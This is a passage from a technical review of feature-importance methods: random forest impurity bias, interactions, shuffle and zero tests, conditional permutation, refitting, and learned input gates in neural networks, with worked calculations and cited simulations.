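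The gap was smaller on measurements from the fruit-fly genome, where the features were more alike. For a yes/no outcome and deep trees, impurity importance had an AUC of 0.60 and MDI-oob had 0.87. With a numeric outcome and leaves of at least 100 samples, both methods had AUCs close to 1.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, trace the bias to overfitting. Each split defines a column that is positive on one side of the threshold, negative on the other and zero outside the node. A tree's predictions exactly match those of a least-squares regression on these columns, and a feature's impurity importance is the training R² of the regression on the columns from that feature's splits. A deep tree is therefore equivalent to a regression with nearly as many columns as samples, and its importances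 are measured on the same data used to fit it.

Their replacement, MDI+, adds the original feature as a column, penalises the coefficients and scores each feature on samples left out of the fit. In the version published in 2025, they report that MDI+ often beat its closest competitor by more than 10% at identifying signal features in simulations based on real datasets.

Researchers are still proposing remedies for this bias. *Just add noise* (2026) targets data that mix numeric and categorical columns. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each feature an interval of scores instead of a single number and penalises features whose apparent importance is unstable. This lowered the scores of uninformative features with many values, although the paper does not claim to remove the bias entirely. All these methods re-score splits that the trees have already made, so they cannot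 recover a relevant feature that the trees never split on.

### How a forest finds an interaction

A tree can use an interaction only after it has split on one of the features involved. On RING, cutting x0 at about 0.06 separates a strip with few positives and removes 4.4% of the label's variance. With 1,000 samples, the best of 2,000 null features removes about 2% by chance (calculated here). So x0 usually gives a better split than the null features when it is among the candidates, and later splits trace out the ring.

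On XOR, no threshold on x0 or x1 reduces the label's variance in the population. Any feature's gain at the first split is due to chance, so each of the m features is chosen with probability 1/m. Once a tree has split on x0, x1 becomes useful. If that split is at 0.3, every sample in the lower node has x0 below 0.5, and x1 separates the labels there perfectly. In the upper node, 71% of the samples have x0 above 0.5, and a split on x1 still removes 18% of the label's variance (calculated here).

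How often does a tree get this far? A thousand samples allow about ten successive halvings, so take a path ten splits deep. The chance that it touches at least one of the two relevant features is 1 − (1 − 2/m)^10 (calculated here):

- With m = 16, it is 74%.
- With m = 2,048, it is 1%.

The partner must then appear among the candidates further down the same path. If each split considers √m of the m features, a common default, this happens on about 53% of all paths when there are 16 features and about 0.1% when there are 2,048. These estimates are rough because real trees are unbalanced.

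A theorem in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) supports the second figure. It covers an XOR rule on features that take the values −1 and 1. For any tree that picks the best split at each step, the chance that a given sample's path ever uses a relevant feature is at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(m − 1), where n is the number of samples and m the number of features. For 1,000 samples and 2,048 features, this gives 1.2%. The bound grows only with the logarithm of n, so raising it to 50% would take about 2^510 samples (calculated here).

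"Interaction" is much easier for a forest because half of its 40 features are relevant, so even random splits often hit one. The forest is also more likely to split on a relevant feature by chance. Because y varies more when x1 is extreme, a cut that isolates a few extreme values of x1 tends to produce a larger accidental difference in means than the same cut on a null feature. A good forest result on "Interaction" is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a single interacting pair among thousands of columns.

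### Simulations without marginal effects

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, measured prediction error on the rule

Y = 10(X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 + noise,

with uniform inputs and 500 samples. The product has no marginal effect, and the other four features always offer a better split. Always predicting the mean gave an error of 1.03, and a tuned random forest reached 0.51. A model that learned the four additive terms perfectly and ignored the product would have an error of 0.69 (calculated here), so the forest did pick up some of the interaction. Two variants did far better. Interaction Forests, which can cut on two features at once, reached 0.15. Random Split Random Forests, which try several random splits and judge each by how well the next split does, reached 0.19. More data did not rescue the ordinary forest, whose error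 with a million samples was still larger than that of either variant with 5,000.

On a rule that is almost a pure interaction, the random forest's prediction error rose from 0.31 with 4 features to 1.34 with 30, compared with 2.16 for predicting the mean. The error of Interaction Forests rose from 0.17 to 0.33. These results don't measure ranking quality directly, but impurity importance cannot reflect a signal that the trees have missed.

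Geneticists have tested the rankings directly on SNPs, single positions in the genome where people differ, coded by how many copies of the rarer variant a person has (0, 1 or 2). Lunetta, Hayward and colleagues (2004), in *Screening large-scale association study data*, reported that forests ranked interacting SNPs far better than one-at-a-time tests did. Winham, Colby and colleagues (2012), in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*, responded that the rules in that study gave the interacting SNPs strong marginal effects.

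Winham and colleagues simulated 500 patients and 500 healthy people, with two interacting SNPs among a total of 10, 100, 500 or 1,000, and counted an SNP as detected if it ranked in the top two. When both interacting SNPs also had marginal effects, detection was high but fell as the number of SNPs grew. When neither had a marginal effect, detection was near zero with 100 or more SNPs. The simulated effects were weak, explaining about 1% of the variation in disease, but stronger interactions without marginal effects were only slightly easier to detect.

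Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, seem to contradict this. In runs with 1,000 people and 100 SNPs, two of which interacted and five of which had separate effects, impurity importance almost always ranked both interacting SNPs in the top seven when effect sizes were moderate. However, *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that the rule they call "Interaction only" contains main effects, because the product of two non-negative counts rises, on average, with each count. The disease probabilities that Wright and colleagues list for one of these settings confirm this. Averaged over the second SNP, the risk is 35%, 42% and 50% for 0, 1 and 2 copies of the first (calculated here), a trend that an ordinary marginal test would find. Even with these main effects, the forest rarely found the pair among 2,500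 SNPs.

### Correlated inputs share the credit or take it over

When two features carry the same information, a tree can use only one of them at each split. Scornet analyses Y = X1 + X2 + αX3 + noise, where X1 and X2 are positively correlated and X3 is independent of both. The first split is on X1 or X2 unless |α| exceeds 2, because a cut on either one also separates the values of the other. The combined importance of X1 and X2 converges to the variance of X1 + X2, but how it is divided between them depends on the tree. At a correlation of 0.94, one valid tree gives X1 98% of the combined importance and another gives it 2% (calculated here from his results).

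Averaging over a forest evens this out. For the redundant pair from the earlier examples, the limiting scores would equal the Shapley scores, so X1 and X2 would tie well ahead of X3. Features in a large group of duplicates can still rank low. If four near-identical columns share a signal with variance 1, each scores about 0.25 and ranks below an independent feature that scores 0.3.

The genetic simulations show how severe this can be. Neighbouring SNPs are often strongly correlated because people inherit them together. In Winham and colleagues' tests with 1,000 SNPs, two of which had separate effects on the disease, impurity importance ranked one of the two in the top two in 73% of runs and the other in 70% when all the SNPs were independent. When both had close duplicates, the figures fell to 8% and 26%. For each of the two, a closely correlated SNP reached the top two more often, in 29%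 and 58% of runs. With one-at-a-time tests, the figures for the true SNPs also fell, from about 75% to 21% and 33%.

A proxy can also get importance that belongs to the features in the rule. In the LASSO example, where the proxy x3 is two thirds of y plus a little independent noise e, the best first split is on x3. If every split considers all three features, this split alone gives x3 credit for 57% of the total variance, so x3 ranks first although its conditional importance is 0 (calculated here). With smaller random subsets of features, x1 and x2 would get some of the first splits, but proxies weaker than the true features would also get splits at nodes where the true features are not candidates.

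In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim to restore the scores of features masked by correlated neighbours. They group features by their correlation given the outcome, then score each feature without letting its correlated neighbours compete with it. They report sensible corrections in their experiments. However, their method would not group x3 with x1 or x2, because once y is fixed, x3 varies only through e, which is unrelated to either. So x3 would still receive importance that should go to x1 and x2.

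## Zero and shuffle tests on a trained network

In the zero test and the shuffle test, a researcher alters a trained network's input features one at a time and measures how much worse its predictions get. LASSO coefficients and impurity importance don't apply to a deep network, which has no single coefficient per feature and no splits. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the shuffle test for random forests in 2001, but it works on any model that makes predictions.

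### The two procedures and their choices

Both tests start from a trained network and never change its weights. The zero test has four steps:

1. Compute the network's loss on a set of samples.
2. Replace every value of one feature with that feature's mean in the training data, which is 0 after standardising.
3. Compute the loss again. The feature's score is the rise.
4. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

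The shuffle test differs only in step 2. It permutes the column, so each sample gets the value of another randomly chosen sample, and usually averages the score over several permutations.

Either test can use the loss on training samples or on held-out samples. Training loss makes null features look useful. If a least-squares model with uncorrelated inputs gives a null feature a small mistaken weight w, zeroing that feature raises the training loss by w² but lowers the held-out loss by w² on average (calculated here for a feature with variance 1).

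Held-out loss avoids this, but held-out sets are usually smaller, so the scores are noisier. By a rough calculation, for a linear model fitted to 8,000 samples of "No Interaction", the zero test ranks x20 above all 20 nulls in about 60% of datasets when it uses the training loss, and in a little under half when it uses the other 2,000 samples. Cross-validation recovers some of the lost precision because every sample is held out once.

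The shuffle test also needs several repeats. For a weak feature in a linear model, the score from one permutation has about twice the variance of the average over all possible permutations. Averaging ten permutations reduces the extra variance to about 10% (calculated here). More repeats do not remove the noise from the choice of held-out samples.

Some features occupy several columns. Software usually encodes a category such as blood type as one-hot columns, which are yes/no columns with exactly one 1 in each row. With three equally common categories, shuffling only one of the columns leaves 44% of the rows with two 1s or none (calculated here). The tester should therefore shuffle all of the feature's columns with the same permutation.

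The mean is a poor replacement for a category too, because the mean of a one-hot column for blood type might be 0.3, while every sample has a 0 or a 1 there. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026), a recent version of the zero test with formal significance levels, treats the one-hot columns as a single feature. It replaces each sample's category with the most common of the other categories, which flips the value of a yes/no feature.

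### Why both tests respond to interactions

Let f(x) be the network's prediction for a sample and f(x̃) its prediction after the test has altered one feature. Expanding the squares shows that the rise in squared loss is

E[(f(x) − f(x̃))²] + 2·E[(y − f(x))·(f(x) − f(x̃))],

where E stands for the average over samples. If f is the best possible prediction, its error y − f(x) averages zero at every value of the inputs, so the last term vanishes. The score is then the average squared change in the prediction.

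In "No Interaction", the best prediction is the sum of the q_d·x_d. Zeroing x_d changes it by q_d·x_d, whose average square is q_d². Shuffling replaces x_d with an unrelated value x_d′, which changes the prediction by q_d·(x_d − x_d′). The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the shuffle score is 2q_d².

In "Interaction", the best prediction is the sum of ten terms such as q·x1·x2. Zeroing x1 removes its term, which has an average square of q². Shuffling x1 changes the term by q·x2·(x1 − x1′), which has an average square of 2q². By symmetry, x2 gets the same scores. Both tests therefore rank the ten tied pairs in the correct order and score all 20 null features at exactly 0, on data where correlation and LASSO produced only noise. This works because x2 keeps its real value while the test alters x1, so the score includes the full effect of their interaction.

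This argument assumes the network has learned the products. If training missed a pair, the prediction doesn't depend on it, and both tests score the pair zero. In *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, Zheng and Raskutti (2025) simulated 1,000 samples from a rule with two-way and three-way products and fitted boosted trees. The zero test, the shuffle test and leave-one-out refitting each found few of the eight relevant features.

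### Where the two tests disagree

With independent inputs, the shuffle score is twice the conditional importance for any rule, not just these two. Once the other features are fixed, f(x) and f(x̃) are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice their variance. Averaging that variance over the other features gives the conditional importance, which is how much the model loses without the feature. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for squared loss and a perfect predictor.

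The zero test has no such guarantee. With independent inputs, its score is the conditional importance plus the average of

(mean prediction over the feature's values − prediction at the feature's mean)²,

with the other features held fixed (calculated here). The extra term vanishes if the prediction is a straight line in that feature, as it is in both simulations. If the prediction is curved, the zero test overstates the feature.

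The overstatement can reverse a ranking. Let A and B be independent standard normal features, and let y = A² + √2.5·B. The scores, all calculated here, are:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance | 2 | 2.5 |
| Shuffle test | 4 | 5 |
| Zero test | 3 | 2.5 |

The variance of A² is 2, because A⁴ averages 3 and A² averages 1. Setting A to zero changes the prediction by A², and the square of that change averages 3. Zero is the mean of A and a typical value, but it gives the lowest prediction A can produce, so the zero test compares the network's predictions with an extreme case. Replacing A with 1 instead would give the correct score of 2.

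The replacement value and the averaging method can matter just as much for yes/no features. Giesecke and colleagues tested their method on a rule with 12 relevant features, including a yes/no feature with a coefficient of 5. Their method ranked this feature first, while the shuffle test ranked it seventh. Flipping the feature changes every prediction by 5, so the squared error rises by about 25 on a typical sample. Replacing it with a mean of 0.5 would change every prediction by only 2.5.

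They also rank features by the median rise in error instead of the mean. For a normally distributed feature with a coefficient of 6, the mean rise is 36 but the median is only about 16, because most samples lie close to the feature's average. The yes/no feature would fall to about sixth place if ranked by the mean (calculated here). A median protects the ranking from a few extreme samples, but it can hide a feature that matters a great deal for 40% of the samples and not at all for the rest.

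### A duplicated feature

Correlated inputs cause a different kind of disagreement. In the earlier example of two exact copies of the outcome, each with variance 1, shuffling either copy raises the averaging network's loss by 0.5, while refitting without that copy doesn't raise the loss at all. Shuffling both copies with the same permutation turns each prediction into the outcome of an unrelated sample and raises the loss by 2.

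When a network averages k copies of a feature, each copy scores 2/k² in a shuffle test, while the whole group still scores 2. With ten copies, each scores 0.02 and ranks below an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.11 (calculated here).

Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that single-feature scores don't determine a pair's joint importance. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or permute pairs of features and refit the model. With 40 features there are 780 pairs, so in practice a researcher would first group the columns by correlation and test each group.

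### Predictions where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch also ran the best-known simulation of what correlation does to the shuffle test. Its rule is linear, with ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except x1 and x2, which have a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. On each dataset of 2,000 samples, Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They ranked the features with a shuffle test and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

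With a correlation of 0, all three models ranked the features correctly, with x1 to x5 tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that a feature's average shuffle score in a least-squares model is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations between features.

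They attribute the inflation to extrapolation. When x1 and x2 rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no samples with a high x1 and a low x2, but shuffling x1 creates many of them. At a correlation of 0.9, about 42% of the shuffled samples fall outside the band around the diagonal that holds 99% of the real ones (calculated here for normally distributed features). In one of their examples, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, so shuffling pregnancy makes it predict for pregnant men.

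Hooker and Mentch ran a smaller experiment that shows what a forest does in such regions. They set y = x1 + noise, so that x2 was a pure proxy, and trained forests on 200 samples at the same correlation. In the empty corners, a tree has no nearby samples to average, so it uses samples from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on its splits. Some trees' predictions there follow x1 and others follow x2. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore depend on x2, although the rule for y doesn't, and x2 scores as important in the shuffle test.

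Networks' errors are less systematic. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same kind of data and found that their predictions agreed along the diagonal but varied widely in the corners. That variation raises the loss after shuffling. A linear model avoids this problem because the rule in this simulation is linear, so a line fitted along the diagonal is also right in the corners.

The effect on networks depends on how well they fit. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with different software and found that shuffling inflated the importance of x1 and x2 for the forest but not for the network. Their network explained 99% of the variance on new data, and the forest 85%. A network that has learned an almost exactly linear function probably continues it into the empty corners, much as the linear model does. More data also helps. In a variant of the simulation by Hooker and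 Mentch, the inflation disappeared at low correlations and shrank at high ones as the sample grew.

The linear model's stable ranking is correct under only one definition of importance. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that twice the conditional importance of x1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, because x2 then carries most of the same information. Under that definition, x1 and x2 should rank below x7, which scores about 0.04. The linear model's shuffle test still gives them about 0.167, level with x3, which matches their coefficients. The forest's inflated ranking matches neither the coefficients nor the conditional importance.

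Linear models can also extrapolate badly when they include products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise products to the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 records and an outcome variance of about 84. A zoning feature received a shuffle score of about 220. With independent inputs and a near-perfect model, no feature can score more than twice the outcome's variance, or about 168, so a score of 220 is a sign of extrapolation even without a ground truth for comparison.

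The zero test also extrapolates, but less than the shuffle test. At a correlation of 0.9, zeroing x1 puts about 25% of the samples outside the 99% band, compared with 42% for shuffling (calculated here).

### What the shuffle test still measures

A defender of the shuffle test can reply that it measures how much the network relies on a feature, and that a network that reacts to x2 in the corners does rely on x2. Let y = x1 + noise, and let x2 be a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Suppose that training produced the model 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2. Weights this far off are common with 300 samples and a noise variance of 1. Shuffling x2 raises the held-out loss by 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.072 (calculated here). If x2 came from a sensor that began to return random readings, the loss would rise by exactly that amount, so 0.072 is the right answer for an engineer who maintains this model.

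For a researcher who wants to learn about the data, the score of 0.072 is a false positive, because x2 adds nothing once x1 is known. The errors in the two weights offset each other on real samples, where x1 and x2 move together, but not after x2 is shuffled. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove for linear models that such a score doesn't go to zero as the held-out set grows, because the training set that determines the weights stays the same.

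Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend using the shuffle test to study data as well. The best possible prediction does not depend on any feature that adds no information beyond the others, so if a model is close to that prediction, its output will hardly change when such a feature changes, even in regions without data. They simulated 5,000 samples of ten normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and the rule Y = X0 + 2·X1 − X4² + X7·X8. With boosted trees, the shuffle test gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero, while the feature's Shapley and marginal scores were clearly positive. They conclude that the shuffle test measures conditional importance, although other researchers have often classed it as a marginal method.

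Chamma and colleagues tested the same claim under harder conditions, with 300 samples and 100 features in ten correlated blocks. Five features, each from a different block, determined the outcome. As the correlation within blocks rose to 0.8, the shuffle test on a deep network flagged far more than the intended 5% of irrelevant features as significant. The defence by Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore holds when samples per feature are plentiful, but fails when training data are scarce and correlations are strong.

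Chamma and colleagues also measured how often relevant features ranked above irrelevant ones, and the ordinary shuffle test did virtually as well as their corrected version at every correlation. A researcher who only needs to rank the features may therefore lose little by using the ordinary test, but one who has to decide which features are relevant needs the correction. Individual features can still be ranked incorrectly. In the example with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the proxy's score of 0.072 would place it above an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.15, which scores 0.045 (calculated here).

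### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. Chamma and colleagues use this procedure for each feature:

1. Train a small model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract its predictions from the actual values to get the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals across samples.
4. Add the shuffled residuals back to the predictions to get a new column.
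5. Put the new column into the unchanged network and record the rise in loss.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and average.

If x1 is high in a sample and x2 correlates strongly with it, the new x2 will also be high, so the samples stay close to the real data. For squared loss and a perfect model, the score is twice the conditional importance, as with ordinary shuffling of independent inputs. Half the score is therefore the quantity that leave-one-out refitting estimates. The table gives values calculated here for four tests on the model 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2, assuming that the refitted models and the model of each feature are perfect.

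| Test | x1 | x2 (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero test | 0.672 | 0.032 |
| Shuffle test | 1.312 | 0.072 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.304 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out refitting | 0.182 | −0.008 |

Conditional permutation gives the proxy, x2, a score of exactly 0 even though the network's weights are wrong. The new x2 has the same relationship to x1 and to the outcome as the real one, so the average loss cannot change. The score is also 0 if the network ignores x2, no matter how badly the small model predicts it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness, meaning that an irrelevant feature scores 0 if either the network or the small model is right.

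In the simulations by Chamma and colleagues, conditional permutation kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5% at every correlation. It requires one extra model for each feature. These models take much less computation than a deep network, but the total still grows with the square of the number of features, because each model takes all the other features as inputs. The residual method also works only for continuous features. For a yes/no or categorical feature, the small model has to predict probabilities, and the test draws new values from them.

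Shuffled residuals can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues show this for two features between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95. If the predicted value is 0.95 and the shuffled residual is 0.1, the new value is 1.05, which is above the feature's maximum. To fix this, they first convert each column to normal scores, replacing each value with the point on a bell curve that has the same rank. They then shuffle the residuals of those scores and convert the results back, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new samples follow the same distribution as the originals if the converted features are jointly normal.

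On the ten-feature simulation, this version brought the scores for the linear model and the network close to the correct conditional scores, while the forest's scores varied more. On the Boston data, it cut the zoning feature's score from about 220 to 0.72. Replacing the column with a knockoff, a synthetic column that imitates the real one's correlations, gave a score of 54. These two scores differ by a factor of 75 on the same model, so conditional scores can depend heavily on how the researcher models the inputs.

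No version of the test can rank near-duplicate features, since each has a conditional importance of about 0. Chamma and colleagues advise removing these duplicates before the test and suggest testing groups of features as a next step.

### Leave-one-out refitting

Leave-one-out refitting needs no model of the inputs. The researcher retrains the network without the feature, using the same settings, and subtracts the full network's held-out loss from the retrained network's. Every prediction is for a real sample, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. The score estimates conditional importance directly, without the factor of two.

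The main drawback of retraining the network without each feature in turn is computing time. Zheng and Raskutti count p + 1 trained models for p features, whereas the zero and shuffle tests use one. The simulations in the running example would need 41 networks, or 205 with five-fold cross-validation. When Giesecke and colleagues timed several methods on 19 features, their version of the zero test ran about four times as fast as the shuffle test and more than a thousand times as fast as the next-fastest significance test.

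Refitting also adds noise, because two networks trained from different random starting weights end with slightly different losses even on identical columns. In "No Interaction", the best possible loss is 3.325, and dropping x20 raises it by 0.0025, or less than 0.1%. If two training runs differed by 0.5% in held-out loss, or about 0.017, that difference would exceed the conditional importance of both x19 and x20, and their ranks would depend on chance (calculated here). The zero and shuffle tests avoid this problem because they measure both losses on the same network. Averaging several networks for each feature would reduce the noise but multiply the computation again.

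Giesecke and colleagues list this extra randomness among their reasons for not retraining. In ten experiments, each with a million training samples and seven null features, refitting wrongly flagged a null feature in 2 of 70 tests at the 5% level, while their own test flagged none. A 5% test should produce about 3.5 false alarms in 70, so two aren't evidence of a fault in refitting. In 1,000 further trials, their test produced the fewest false alarms of the tests compared. This fits the earlier calculation that zeroing a null feature slightly improves held-out predictions, which keeps the false alarm rate below the nominal level.

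Zheng and Raskutti seem to contradict the claim about noise by proving that, as the sample grows, the variance of the refitting score is no larger than that of the zero test, which they call dropout. But their theorem applies to models whose predictions are close to the best possible, and it leaves out random variation between training runs. On real data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that refitting varied more from run to run than conditional permutation did, and they consider refitting's rankings less reliable for that reason.

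Correlation makes refitting less reliable too. Zheng and Raskutti simulated 1,000 samples with 20 features, including a proxy whose correlation with a relevant feature was as high as 0.9. Using boosted trees, neural networks and a kernel method, they compared refitting with the generalized covariance measure, which predicts both the feature and the outcome from all the other features, then tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. Refitting was more sensitive to the correlation between features and produced more false discoveries.

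*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) reports that the standard significance test is also unreliable for a feature that adds nothing. Both the difference in loss and its variance shrink towards zero, so the bell-curve approximation behind a t-test fails. Fitting the second network on separate data restores the variance, but each network then has fewer samples, and the test misses many more relevant features.

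The generalized covariance measure cannot replace refitting when features interact. In "Interaction", no feature can be predicted from the others, so the residual of x1 is x1. Its average product with the outcome is q·E[x1²·x2], which is 0 because x2 averages 0. The measure would therefore give all 40 features a score of zero (calculated here), as an ordinary correlation does. Refitting gives each member of a pair a score of q² if the networks learn the products.

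## Rankings learned inside the network

The zero and shuffle tests alter one input at a time in a trained network. Other methods attach an adjustable switch or weight to every input and train all of these together, with a penalty for each input that stays in use. Papers on feature ranking for deep learning usually propose a method of this kind and compare it with the baselines.

### Dropout Feature Ranking

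Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data. It sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero during training, at a rate that the researcher fixes in advance. In *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, Chang and colleagues apply dropout to the inputs and let training choose a separate rate for each one:

1. Train a network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Give each input j a keep probability θ_j, starting at 0.5. Its dropout rate is 1 − θ_j.
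3. For each sample, draw a switch z_j for every input, equal to 1 with probability θ_j and 0 otherwise, and multiply the input by its switch.
4. Compute the loss below and adjust the keep probabilities to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many passes through the data (200 on the two simulations), then rank the inputs from lowest to highest dropout rate.

The loss is

L(θ) = average over samples of [ ℓ(y, f(x1·z1, …, xp·zp)) + λ·(z1 + … + zp) ],

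where f is the frozen network and ℓ is its ordinary prediction loss. The second term charges λ for every input kept. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion possible subsets, and random switching samples from them without listing them.

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, but a switch jumps from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues therefore replace it with

z = sigmoid( [log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t ),

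where u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function squeezes any number into that range, and t is 0.1. At θ = 0.5, about 89% of the draws fall within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 (calculated here), so z still behaves much like a switch.

### The penalty weight

Chang and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation and raise it gradually from zero over the first 30 passes, so that the penalty does not remove inputs before the rates have had time to adjust. On hospital records, a large λ pushed most keep probabilities towards 0, while a very small λ left them all near 1.

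A calculation on "No Interaction" shows why. If the frozen network is the best predictor, dropping x_d adds q_d² to the squared loss. The expected total is then

3.325 + Σ [ q_d²·(1 − θ_d) + λ·θ_d ].

This is linear in each θ_d, so the minimum is at θ_d = 1 if q_d² exceeds λ and at θ_d = 0 if it does not. The published λ for this dataset is 0.1, which would keep x1 to x14 and drop the other 26 inputs. With the smooth switch, the best θ_d falls between 0 and 1 only for inputs whose q_d² is within about 10% of λ (calculated here).

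Training to full convergence would therefore split the inputs into two groups without ranking them within each group. The order comes from how fast the rates change. Under plain gradient descent, the rates of inputs with a larger q_d² rise faster or fall more slowly, so stopping early gives the correct order. The ranking depends on the length of training as well as λ.

In "Interaction", keeping both members of a pair adds 2λ to the loss and removes q², so a pair is kept only if q² is above 2λ. The published λ is 1, and the largest q² is also 1. Taken at face value, these settings eventually push every input towards 0, and the ranking shows which inputs fall most slowly (calculated here).

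Chang and colleagues expect random switching to beat LASSO on correlated inputs because it tests each input alongside many different subsets of the others. The example of two exact copies supports this only when the penalty λ is small. Suppose the frozen network averages the copies and the outcome has variance 1. Removing one copy raises the error by 0.25, and removing both raises it by 1. The penalized loss is therefore lowest with both copies if λ is below 0.25, with one copy if λ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and with neither if λ is above 0.75 (calculated here). In the middle range, which copy is kept is random, as it is in LASSO.

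### One penalised weight per input

Deep Feature Selection is an older method from genomics. It multiplies each input by its own weight w_j before the first hidden layer, and it trains these weights together with the rest of the network to minimise

prediction loss of f(w1·x1, …, wp·xp) + λ·(|w1| + … + |wp|).

The weights start at 1, and the final size of each one serves as the input's importance.

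The size of w_j is a poor guide to importance because its scale is arbitrary. Halving w_j and doubling every first-layer weight attached to input j leaves the predictions unchanged but halves that input's penalty. Unless something also limits the first-layer weights, training can shrink every w_j towards zero without losing accuracy. Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, add that theory justifies reading importance from shrunken weights only in linear models.

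Ordinary gradient descent also rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, so the researcher has to pick a cutoff afterwards. Ranking features by the order in which their weights reach zero as the penalty increases, as in LASSO, would avoid comparing the sizes of the weights. Chang and colleagues estimate that this would take hundreds of penalty settings, each chosen by hand, so they rank by size at a single setting.

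In *Feature Selection Based on a Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints*, Bugata and Drotár (2020) add a layer with one unit for each input the researcher wants to select. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. Two opposing constraints fix the scale of the weights. Their absolute values may add up to at most 1, but the variance of the weighted sum must be at least 1. Two independent standardised inputs with weights of 0.5 give a variance of only 0.5, which violates the second constraint. Bugata and Drotár prove that, unless two inputs are perfectly correlated, the only solution puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single input. Training enforces the constraints through penalties, so trained networks only approximate this solution, and two units can select the same input.

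Freezing the network also fixes the scale, since the first layer can no longer compensate for a smaller w_j. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) freezes the network and allows no negative weights. On "No Interaction" with a perfect network, the weight of x_d would be 1 − λ/(2q_d²), or 0 if that is negative (calculated here). Unlike the keep probabilities, these weights have graded optimal values, but the highest ones are close together. At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.950 for x1 and 0.945 for x2, and small estimation errors can reverse their order.

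The paper tested the layer on two synthetic datasets. On XOR with 2 relevant inputs out of 50, the layer ranked the two relevant inputs highest in every fold, using a network that was 99.9% accurate. On a dataset with 30 relevant inputs out of 100, about 27 of the layer's top 30 inputs were relevant, while other methods applied to the same frozen network found 29 or 30. The network had evidently learned to use nearly all the relevant inputs, so the layer caused the misses.

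### Stochastic gates

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) trains the switches and the network at the same time. Each input has a gate

z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d)),

where ε_d is normally distributed noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, and μ_d starts at 0.5. Training minimises

average prediction loss of f(x1·z1, …, xp·zp) + λ·Σ Φ(μ_d/σ).

Φ(μ_d/σ) is the probability that gate d is open, meaning above zero, so the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. Because the penalty depends on the number of inputs used and not on the size of the weights, larger weights in the next layer cannot reduce the penalty for an open gate, as they can in Deep Feature Selection. After training, the noise disappears and each gate takes the value max(0, min(1, μ_d)).

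On the paper's synthetic datasets, every gate ended at 0 or 1, so the method selects a set of inputs but does not rank them within the set. A finer ranking would require using μ_d itself or repeating the training with different penalties.

The noise lets training recover a discarded input. Without noise, a gate at zero blocks all signal, so gradient descent never reopens it. In a linear test with 60 samples, the noisy version reopened the gate of a relevant input after about 4,000 passes, while the noise-free version left it shut.

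The type of noise affects how repeatable the selection is. The paper compared its gates, which use normal noise, with gates based on the logistic distribution family, which includes the Dropout Feature Ranking switch. Across 20 random starts, both versions learned to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels. The variance in the number of selected pixels was 1 for the normal noise and 3.8 for the logistic noise, which produces extreme values more often.

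Joint training also changes what happens to duplicate features. A network that can still adjust its weights can perform just as well using only one of two exact copies, so the optimal solution drops the other at any positive penalty.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear path to the network, so that the prediction is

b1·x1 + … + bp·xp + g(x),

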